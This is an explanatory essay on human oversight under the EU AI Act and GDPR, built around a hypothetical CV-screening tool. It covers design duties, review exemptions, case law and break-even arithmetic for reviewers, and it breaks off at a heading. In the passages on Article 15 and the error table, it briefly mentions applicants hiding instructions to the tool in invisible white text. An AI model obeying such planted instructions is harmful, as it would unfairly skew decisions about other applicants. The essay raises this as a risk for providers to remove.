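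The employer should also decide in advance when a problem must be escalated. For example, the recruiter could be required to tell the personnel manager after three wrong rejections with the same cause. The manager would then contact the provider and have a person assess all similar applications. Separately, under Article 26(5), if the employer has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the tool.

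Applicants can also help find mistakes. Under Article 26(11), the employer must tell them that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. An applicant who knows this and has somewhere to complain may report a misread degree that the recruiter missed.

AESIA recommends logging both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. The company should also log how long the recruiter spent on the application and a short reason for each override. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. The company could sensibly keep its own notes for the same period.

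The log records how often the recruiter disagrees with the tool, but not how often she is right. If she overrides 2% of recommendations, the tool may be very good or she may be barely reading the CVs. To find out, the company can use what AESIA calls a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs and the company analyses how people respond. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted mistake in live use could lead to a real one.

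The company could run this test before real applicants apply, using the same screen and time limits that the recruiter will have later. If she misses most of the planted mistakes, or catches them only by distrusting everything, the company can give her more time, change her training or ask the provider for a better screen.

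## Reducing error in the system before relying on people

The provider should remove as many of the tool's mistakes as it can before an employer relies on a recruiter to catch the rest. The Act sets this order mainly through the risk management rules in Article 9, which put improving the system ahead of preparing the people who use it.

### The order in Article 9(5)

The provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text, it must do this in three ways:

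- (a) It eliminates or reduces the risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development.
- (b) Where appropriate, it adds measures to control the risks that it cannot eliminate.
- (c) It gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

For the hiring tool, testing on foreign degrees belongs under (a). The recruiter's power to reverse a rejection fits best under (b), and a training session for the employer's staff belongs under (c). The literacy duty is separate, since it also binds the employer, but it works the same way as (c).

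Article 9(5) doesn't call this an order of priority, but its wording supports one. Point (b) covers only risks that "cannot be eliminated", and the provider has to attempt (a) to find out which those are. A provider would therefore have a weak case for treating the list as a checklist and relying on the recruiter wherever she is cheaper than a better model. Article 14(2) supports the same order, since it aims oversight "in particular" at risks that persist after the other requirements are applied. The phrase "in particular" allows a recruiter to double-check something the provider has already fixed, but it doesn't excuse the provider from fixing it.

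The principle of making a system safer before relying on its users comes from product safety law. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) requires manufacturers to take three steps "in the order given": make the machine as safe as possible, add protective measures such as guards, and warn users and specify any training. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), and keeps the phrase "in the order given". The European Union's medical device rules, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), list nearly the same steps "in the following order of priority". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, found that the Commission's first draft of the AI provision closely followed the medical device rules. The AI Act lists the three steps but does not include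 the wording about priority.

Machinery law is also stricter about what a manufacturer can expect of people. The Machinery Regulation describes an emergency stop as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and the manufacturer should avoid monitoring tasks that require lengthy concentration. A recruiter who spends a minute checking each of 680 rejections does such a task for more than eleven hours.

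The comparison is limited because a guard can make it physically impossible to touch a blade, but no design makes it impossible to misjudge who would be a good planner. More of the risk will therefore reach steps (b) and (c) in hiring than in a sawmill.

### What each design duty can prevent

Article 10 requires providers to train and test the system on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose, and to look for biases and gaps. These data requirements would help the Portuguese graduate most directly, because a provider that sells across the EU could hardly call a collection of Dutch and English CVs representative.

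Representative data can still reproduce poor hiring decisions, such as a habit of passing over people with career breaks. To find such a pattern, the provider may need information that data protection law normally stops it from using, such as applicants' health or ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, allows this in exceptional cases, if other data (including synthetic data) would not be enough and the provider deletes the sensitive data afterwards. The Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. Now an employer may also do it to check its own tool, although Article 4a does not require it to.

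Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure for any of them (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Under Article 9(8), the provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance.

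A general accuracy figure would be simple to enforce but easy to misread. The hiring tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, so it is 90% accurate, but it rejects 80 of the 260 suitable applicants, or 31%. A tool that rejected everyone would be 74% accurate, because 740 of the 1,000 applicants are unsuitable.

Now suppose the provider lowers the cut-off score so that the tool recommends 300 interviews instead of 200, and 40 of the extra 100 people are suitable. Wrongful rejections fall from 80 to 40, but the tool also recommends 60 more unsuitable people, and its accuracy drops to 88%. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A wrongful rejection can involve discrimination, while an unnecessary interview mostly takes up the employer's time. The less accurate setting may therefore be better under the Act, even though a single legal minimum of 90% accuracy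 would have ruled it out.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the provider largely chooses how to measure its own product. It can declare overall accuracy and say little about accuracy for foreign graduates, unless a standard or an authority requires more.

The robustness and cybersecurity requirements cover errors that an overseer has almost no chance of catching. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction to the tool in white text on a white page, where the recruiter cannot see it. If the tool keeps learning after its sale, Article 15 also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Otherwise, every wrong rejection that the recruiter confirms could become a new training example. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in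 these provisions.

Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that can reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. The instructions don't prevent errors by themselves, but they can stop an employer from buying a tool for the wrong job and, if someone passes them on to the recruiter, show her where to look for errors.

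### When the tool runs on someone else's model

Many screening tools probably now rely on a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, like those behind chatbots. The companies that make these models have different duties, which already apply. Under Article 53, they must document the model and inform the companies that build on it, among other things. For the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

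None of this requires the model to read a Portuguese CV correctly. The Act makes the provider of the screening tool responsible for that, although the provider didn't build the model and may be unable to retrain it. The provider can still test the model on CVs, add its own checks or switch to a competitor's model. Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 25(4) will require the provider to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

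An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a CV screener can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the design duties itself. The chatbot's original provider must then share known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the terms of use include such a statement, the employer could be responsible for a design that it can neither inspect nor change.

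### How much is "technically feasible"?

On a strict reading, a provider must remove every error that current technology can remove, whatever the cost. On a looser reading, it could stop once a further improvement would cost more than it is worth.

The strict reading has already caused problems in medical device regulation. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", and in 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that treated this as "as low as reasonably practicable". As Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount, the standards body then clarified that European law left no room for economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

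Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that such a rule encourages companies to hide their compromises. They preferred a test of reasonableness, under which a provider openly explains why it stopped adding safeguards. A provider can always add another, and a small provider needs to know when it has done enough.

They wrote before the legislators agreed on the final text, which only partly follows their advice. The phrase "technically feasible" comes from Parliament's amendments. Parliament also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged" acceptable and providers to weigh their measures against the system's benefits, but the final Article 9 includes neither requirement. This suggests the legislators did not want an open cost-benefit test at the design stage. The medical device rules, by contrast, expressly limit risk reduction to what doesn't worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

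Cost is still relevant. Article 9(3) limits the provider's risk-management duties to risks that it can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information, and Article 9(4) refers to an "appropriate balance" between measures. The wording is also inconsistent, because Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk from feedback loops "as far as possible". It is hard to tell whether this is meant to be stricter than "technically feasible" or is left over from an earlier draft.

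The most workable reading is probably that a provider must use a known technique if it removes the error and leaves the tool able to do its job. Cost can still matter under Article 9(3), for example if a fix would take a year of work and help only two applicants. But a provider couldn't refuse an affordable fix just because relying on recruiters to catch the error is cheaper. Courts haven't tested this reading because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

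The phrase has one advantage over a fixed number, because what is feasible changes as the technology improves. An older tool that matched keywords might have needed a long list of foreign degree names, whereas a current language model can translate most of them. The provider of the hiring tool would now struggle to argue that recognising a Portuguese degree is not feasible.

### Which errors the hiring tool's provider must remove

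| Error | What the provider can do | What it may leave to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't recognise a foreign degree | Test CVs from across the EU and show "unknown" where there is no match | The degrees still marked "unknown" |
| A CV contains hidden instructions to the tool | Remove text that a human reader can't see | Almost nothing |
| The tool gives lower scores to people with career breaks | Compare results across groups and correct the scoring | Cases where recent experience really matters |
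| A scanned CV is too blurred to read | Withhold the score and flag the file | Reading the CV |
| An applicant without a degree ran deliveries for a family shop for ten years | State that the tool undervalues informal experience | Judging whether the experience is relevant |

The errors in the first three rows follow a pattern, so the provider can find them by testing before it sells the tool. A recruiter would find them hard to spot because she sees one applicant at a time. The shopkeeper's son, by contrast, is an unusual case. The relevant facts are on the page, and the judgement of a person who knows the job is a better guide to them than a score.

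Even so, the provider can leave his case to the recruiter only if a recruiter is likely to read his application. Article 9(5) requires providers to consider the training they can expect of the deployer and the context in which it will presumably use the system. If the provider knows that most customers read only the interview list, it knows that most will not review rejections, even if its documentation lists that review as a safeguard. The provider could instead have the tool put applicants like him in a third group, "not assessed", which the employer must open before closing the vacancy.

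### Two changes from 2026

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" technical measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent it.

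Human oversight or literacy training would be a poor substitute here. The user is often the person who wants the harmful image, so teaching them how the system works doesn't protect the victim, and the harm may begin before anyone reviews the output. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council list measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its outputs. Some of the other measures still involve people, including the handling of complaints.

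Even this ban leaves room for judgement, because the measures only have to be reasonable for the specific system. But the recitals explain that adequate measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output, so the provider needs evidence that its safeguards work. A similar explanation of "technically feasible" would make Article 9 much easier to apply to hiring.

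The Digital Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators wanted to avoid overlapping rules and made the Commission responsible for ensuring a consistent level of protection.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake does not engage and the driver has to stop the vehicle himself. In their view, responsibility for such risks must stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology, not pass to workers. They also point out that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication, such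 as Article 9(10), which lets a manufacturer combine its AI risk management with the procedures that other EU laws require.

Their complaint about a two-year gap is less convincing. The Act's own requirements for AI in products would not have applied before 2 August 2028 either, because the same regulation postponed them. Workers have instead lost certainty about the content of the rules. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but, as Ståhl and Romani argue, a standard cannot create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

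The Machinery Regulation also addresses AI. It requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task, and their software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions. But the manufacturer keeps those records only to prove compliance if an authority asks for them, so that provision would give the forklift driver no right to see why the brake failed.

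## When human review removes a duty on the system

Article 9 makes the overseer a second line of protection, after the system's design. Three other rules, two in the AI Act and one in the GDPR, give people a larger role, because they lift a legal duty or restriction if a person does enough of the work.

| Rule | What falls away | What a person must do | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | All high-risk duties, for provider and deployer | Make the assessment, leaving the system only minor tasks around it | No, from 2 December 2027 |
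| AI Act, Article 50(4) | The deployer's duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest | Review the substance, while someone holds editorial responsibility | Yes, since August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The ban on significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Take a real part in the decision | Yes, since 2018 |

### Article 6(3): small tasks around a human assessment

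A system for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, escapes high-risk status if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications
- improve the result of a finished human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a written decision
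- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless there is "proper human review"
- perform a preparatory task, such as indexing files

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or likely performance at work.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". For example, a system does not qualify for the exemption just because its instructions require a recruiter to approve every recommendation.

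Two consecutive paragraphs of the Commission's draft seem to contradict each other because they address different questions. In the first, the Commission writes that human involvement has no effect on classification, and in the second that its type and degree may play a role. Whether a use is on the Annex III list depends only on the system's intended purpose, and a CV screener is for recruitment regardless of who signs the rejection. Under Article 6(3), classification then depends on what the system does within that use, and the amount of work people do helps to show how much is left for the software.

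If a recruiter reads every CV and writes her own assessments, software that then checks them for contradictions may be exempt, because she has done the assessing. If the software ranks the applicants instead, her approval of the ranking does not make it exempt. The European Commission regards scoring or ranking input as more than a narrow procedural task, and producing a specific recommendation as more than preparation.

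Even the condition that mentions human review requires a person to finish an assessment before the system runs. The system may then flag a decision that departs from earlier ones. For the review to be "proper", the reviewer must consider the system's result together with the elements of the original assessment, and the system should also explain the discrepancy.

The logistics company's screening tool fails to qualify for the exemption on both grounds, since it makes recommendations and profiles applicants. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that recruitment and credit systems usually profile people in some way. Profiling staff also rules out the exemption. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption because it evaluates the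 recruiters' personal characteristics.

One weakness of the exemption is that it depends on the kind of task, not on how often the system makes mistakes. According to the Commission, a system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate risk assessment. For example, a program that only converts CVs into a standard form turns unstructured data into structured data, which is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. But if the program omits a candidate's Portuguese degree, a recruiter who reads only the form won't know about it.

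The draft partly addresses this problem by treating the converter and the screening tool as one high-risk system if the converter feeds the tool and the two together influence individual decisions. The case is harder if the converter is sold separately to an employer whose recruiters do all the assessing. The Commission wants the conditions for exemption read narrowly, and an authority could argue that a program influences the outcome if it selects which facts a recruiter sees. If the converter is exempt, its provider has no accuracy duty and the employer has no oversight duty, but the literacy duty still applies.

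Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database, where a buyer can check the claim. A market surveillance authority can reclassify the system and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules.

The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 July. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter issue *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively. The examples may change, but the central point will probably hold because the Act itself ties classification to a system's intended purpose.

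### Article 50(4): an editor in place of a label

Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Human review does not remove the duty to disclose realistic AI-made images, audio and video ("deep fakes").

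The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) require a reviewer with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Editorial control requires the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the grammar, giving cursory approval or having a second AI system review the text is not enough. If anyone uses AI to change the substance after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

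If the logistics company were listed on a stock exchange, it could publish an AI-written sustainability report without a label, provided that its compliance staff, for example, had reviewed the content and the company took responsibility for it. The European Commission also expects the publisher to make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

The European Commission approved the content of these guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The duty itself has applied since 2 August.

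Human review is a sensible substitute for the label here. The label warns readers that a machine produced the text and that perhaps nobody checked it. Once a competent editor has checked it, the warning is much less necessary, because readers are in the same position as with any other edited article. The editor can also see the whole text and look up its claims, whereas a recruiter sees a score without knowing how the tool arrived at it.

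The exception lifts only the duty to inform readers. Providers of generative systems must still mark their output, and the exception does not allow anyone to build a less accurate system. But nobody has to show that the editor catches false statements. If a careful editor misses a false figure, the exception still applies, and readers see the figure without a warning.

### Article 22: when a decision is still automated

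The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

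This matters to applicants now, before the AI Act's high-risk duties start. The GDPR's recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. If the logistics company lets its tool send rejection emails by itself, it therefore needs one of Article 22's exceptions. If a recruiter really makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, but the rest of the GDPR does. Much of the case law concerns whether a person really made the decision.

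A group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver brought three cases in the Netherlands against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to get fuller access to their personal data. In 2021 they won a partial victory over Ola's automated wage penalties. Their lawyer told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a court had found workers to be subject to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

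The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that its staff reviewed these decisions. The court examined the reviews in practice and found them to be "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database. The court also ruled that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

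According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, the drivers in the Ola case wanted to know about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how Ola allocated rides. Across the Uber and Ola rulings, the court treated the deactivations, fraud scores, ride allocation, pricing and driver ratings as automated decisions.

The drivers won access to information. The law firm BDK Advokati reports that Uber had wrongly refused requests from three of the four plaintiffs in one case, while the fourth had not sufficiently shown a wrongful refusal. The firm concludes that a reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision. Uber returned to court in October 2023 over its failure to comply with the ruling and lost again.

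**SCHUFA.** The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a score that one company calculates and another uses. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and she went to court.

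The CJEU applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for its effects, the German court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The CJEU therefore held that the score played a "determining role" and that producing it was itself an automated decision, even though a bank then decided whether to lend.

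The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally lacks the information. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. It left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

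Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, pointed out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might not be a decision if banks regularly departed from it. The rate of disagreement is therefore important but ambiguous evidence. If a tool were 99% accurate, even a perfect recruiter would agree with it in "almost all cases", so a court would also need to look at how she reached her decisions.

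It is also uncertain how far SCHUFA applies within one organisation. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, whereas an employer that runs its own screening tool both produces the score and acts on it. But this difference may not protect an employer whose recruiter rejects everyone below a certain score, because under the Amsterdam approach the recruiter's review would probably be symbolic.

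**Guidance and later rulings.** The EU's data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in another credit case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Mike (2026) argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that explainable AI (techniques that show how a system reached its result) is essential to meeting these transparency obligations.

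In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require measures to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies, and must provide a right to human intervention. An organisation that adds a human reviewer does not need such an authorisation, so the rule gives it an incentive to add one. If courts accepted weak reviewers, applicants would lose the required safeguards against system errors and get almost nothing in return.

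### A checklist for meaningful human involvement

The following questions draw on the Article 22 cases and guidance and on the Commission's two sets of guidelines, and no single rule contains them all. An organisation that can answer them well has a good argument that its human review is enough to remove the duty.

1. Does the person decide before the outcome takes effect? The company must hold the rejection emails until she has.
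2. Can she change the outcome herself, without asking permission or being penalised for it?
3. Does she know the subject? A recruiter who has never hired a planner may not recognise a relevant degree.
4. Does she examine the case itself, with all the relevant information? For an applicant this means the CV as well as the score.
5. Does she have enough time? None of the rulings discussed here sets a minimum, but a target of 200 applications an hour would be hard to defend.
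6. Does she sometimes disagree with the system, and can she give reasons both when she does and when she doesn't?
7. Does the outcome stay as she left it? If software re-ranks the shortlist overnight, the company is back to an automated decision.
8. Is it clear who answers for the result?
9. Can the organisation prove all this? Uber described a review process, but the court wanted to know what the reviews achieved.

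Perfect answers would take the logistics company outside Article 22, but the screening tool would still be high-risk. Its provider would have to meet the design duties from December 2027, unless the exemption for older systems applies.

### Green's objection: reviewers can make bad systems acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, disputes the checklist's premise that a well-supported reviewer protects people. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, and others require human discretion or "meaningful" human input.

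The policies rely on overseers to notice bad outputs and correct them, but Green concludes from the experimental research that people can't do this reliably. If he is right, oversight fails to prevent most of the harm. It also makes the system look safe, so an agency can adopt a flawed tool that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who approved the output.

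Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, described this shift of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technological system. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation and displays they had to work with.

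The recruiter could easily end up in this position. She has one minute to review each of 680 rejections, and she is logged as having confirmed the Portuguese graduate's. The company can say that a trained person reviewed the application, even though the provider chose the training data and the company itself set the one-minute limit.

The eighth question on the checklist therefore calls for caution, because making the recruiter answerable for everything would create a crumple zone, in which she takes the blame for failures she had little control over. Article 50(4) is a better model because whoever holds editorial responsibility must also have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and that can be the publishing company. In hiring, the employer should be responsible for the workload and the choice of tool, and the recruiter only for what she could reasonably have noticed.

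Green wants to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

The second stage doesn't transfer well to a private logistics company, because a public vote on its recruitment software isn't realistic. The first stage does transfer, since an employer could test its recruiter with the tool on past applications before using it on new ones. The AI Act doesn't require such a test. Article 27 will require public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures, but not to show that those measures work.

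The European Parliament once took a view close to Green's. In an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, it warned that a human in the loop is "not feasible in all cases" as a corrective mechanism, and called for safety by design together with meaningful oversight. The Act's recitals do not include that warning.

Green's criticism is strongest against Article 22, where a person's involvement removes a prohibition and nobody has to show that the person catches errors. It is weaker against Article 6(3), because that exemption mostly depends on the system doing little, and against Article 14, which adds an overseer to the design duties without removing any of them.

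### What a reviewer offers besides accuracy

Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they correct the algorithm. The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that the law also involves people for other reasons, such as protecting the dignity of those affected and justifying decisions to them. A reviewer could be worth having for these reasons even if she did not make decisions more accurate.

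The dignity argument is that someone whose livelihood depends on a decision should be able to have another person consider her case and take responsibility for the reasons. Many applicants would probably want this even from a recruiter who makes slightly more mistakes than the tool. But a recruiter who clicks "confirm" after a few seconds gives the applicant no more consideration than the software did, and the company may mislead her by saying a person reviewed her application.

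Being able to contest a decision is a more practical benefit, and part of Green's objection does not apply to it. The Portuguese graduate knows what her degree is, so if she learns why the tool rejected her, she can explain the mistake to a recruiter who would never have found it alone. The recruiter then only needs to listen, check what she says and have the power to reverse the rejection.

Human reviewers are also useful in cases the designers didn't foresee, like that of the shopkeeper's son. Such cases may be so rare that correcting them barely changes the tool's overall accuracy, but they can matter a great deal to the people affected. A right to human review gives those people a chance to explain circumstances for which the software has no category.

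These are good reasons to keep a person in the process, but they don't justify a less accurate tool. Contesting a decision helps only applicants who know that something went wrong and have the energy to complain. If one in ten of the 80 wrongly rejected applicants complained, even a perfect appeals process would help only eight.

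## Calculating what an overseer adds

A recruiter who reviews the screening tool's recommendations will correct some mistakes and make some of her own. The data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions warned that adding a human to a decision "does not inherently ensure better outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). Whether she improves the results depends on how often the tool is wrong, how many of its mistakes she corrects and how many of its correct recommendations she overturns. All the figures below for the tool and its overseers are illustrative.

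### The break-even point

Let e be the system's error rate, h the catch rate and f the false override rate. The overseer misses a share 1 − h of the system's errors, so e(1 − h) of all outputs stay wrong. She also overturns a share f of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − e)f. Together:

final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without an overseer, the final error rate is e. An overseer lowers it only if she corrects more errors than she creates, that is, if e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f. The two are equal when e = f/(h + f). If e is below that value, the same overseer makes the results worse.

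Suppose the recruiter reviews all 1,000 applications, catches 50% of the tool's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct recommendations.

| Errors by the tool | Errors she corrects | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 50 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 60 (6%) | 30 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| 20 (2%) | 10 | 10 | 29 | 39 |

Her break-even point is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%. She is as careful in the last row as in the first, but with the better tool she has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct recommendations to overturn. With only 20 errors to find, about three in four of her overrides are wrong.

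The same arithmetic can compare an overseer with a better design. If the tool has a 10% error rate, adding the recruiter leaves 77 errors. If the provider instead improves the tool to 6% and nobody reviews it, 60 remain. Adding the recruiter to the improved tool removes only about two more errors and takes her 50 hours, at three minutes per application. But if the provider could only reach 8%, the tool alone would leave 80 errors, so the recruiter would be a slightly better safeguard than the improvement.

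### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every output as either right or wrong, and it assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch. That is reasonable when the only options are an interview and a rejection, because reversing a wrong recommendation gives the right one, but less so when the reviewer has to replace a wrong figure with the right one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance, therefore separates detecting an error from correcting it. When people reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if reviewers corrected every real error in those cases, but only 17 did if they corrected 60% of those errors.

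The recruiter's corrections can also get lost. If she notices half of the tool's 100 errors but a fifth of her corrections never reach the final list, her catch rate is 40%, and 87 errors remain.

The overseer must also see the outputs. If she reads only the 200 interview recommendations, she corrects 10 errors and introduces about five, which leaves 95 errors.

Some models of human review assume that reviewers make no mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does this to study how the review budget and the rule for selecting cases affect performance. In the formula, this means h = 100% and f = 0. Review can then never do harm, so an employer can't use such a model to decide whether to add a reviewer.

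The least safe assumption is that h and f stay the same as the tool improves. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

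A recruiter with a very accurate tool may likewise override it less often, both rightly and wrongly. If her catch rate fell to 30% and her false override rate to 1%, the tool with 20 errors would end up with about 24 after her review. That is fewer errors than the table shows, but still more than with no review.

Reviewers' motivation may fall too. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people consistently checking outputs rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Most of the reviewers' effort then goes into outputs that are already correct.

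### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, every mistake has counted the same. If one missed error is as bad as r false overrides, the overseer is worth having when r·e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f, and the break-even point becomes f/(r·h + f). If a missed error is five times as bad as a false override (r = 5), the recruiter's break-even point falls from 5.7% to 1.2%, and she is useful even with the 2% tool. If a false override is three times as bad as a missed error (r = 1/3), the break-even point rises to about 15%, and she does more harm than good even with the 10% tool.

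Hiring is more complicated because either kind of mistake can lead to a wrongful rejection or an unnecessary interview. The next table shows these outcomes separately, on the assumption that the better tool's errors split as before, with four wrongful rejections for every unnecessary interview.

| | Wrongful rejections | Unnecessary interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% tool alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
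| 10% tool with recruiter | 45 | 32 | 77 |
| 2% tool alone | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 2% tool with recruiter | 15 | 24 | 39 |

With the 2% tool, the recruiter nearly doubles the number of errors, but suitable applicants' chances stay about the same. The extra errors are mostly interviews with unsuitable people. An employer would consider these interviews a waste of time, while a regulator concerned with fundamental rights might not mind them much.

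Suitable applicants would do better if she reviewed only the rejections, since she then couldn't turn down anyone the tool had rightly recommended. Wrongful rejections would fall to 40 with the 10% tool and to 8 with the 2% tool. If the employer has her read only the interview list, she can add wrongful rejections but can't correct any.

### Why suspicion raises both rates

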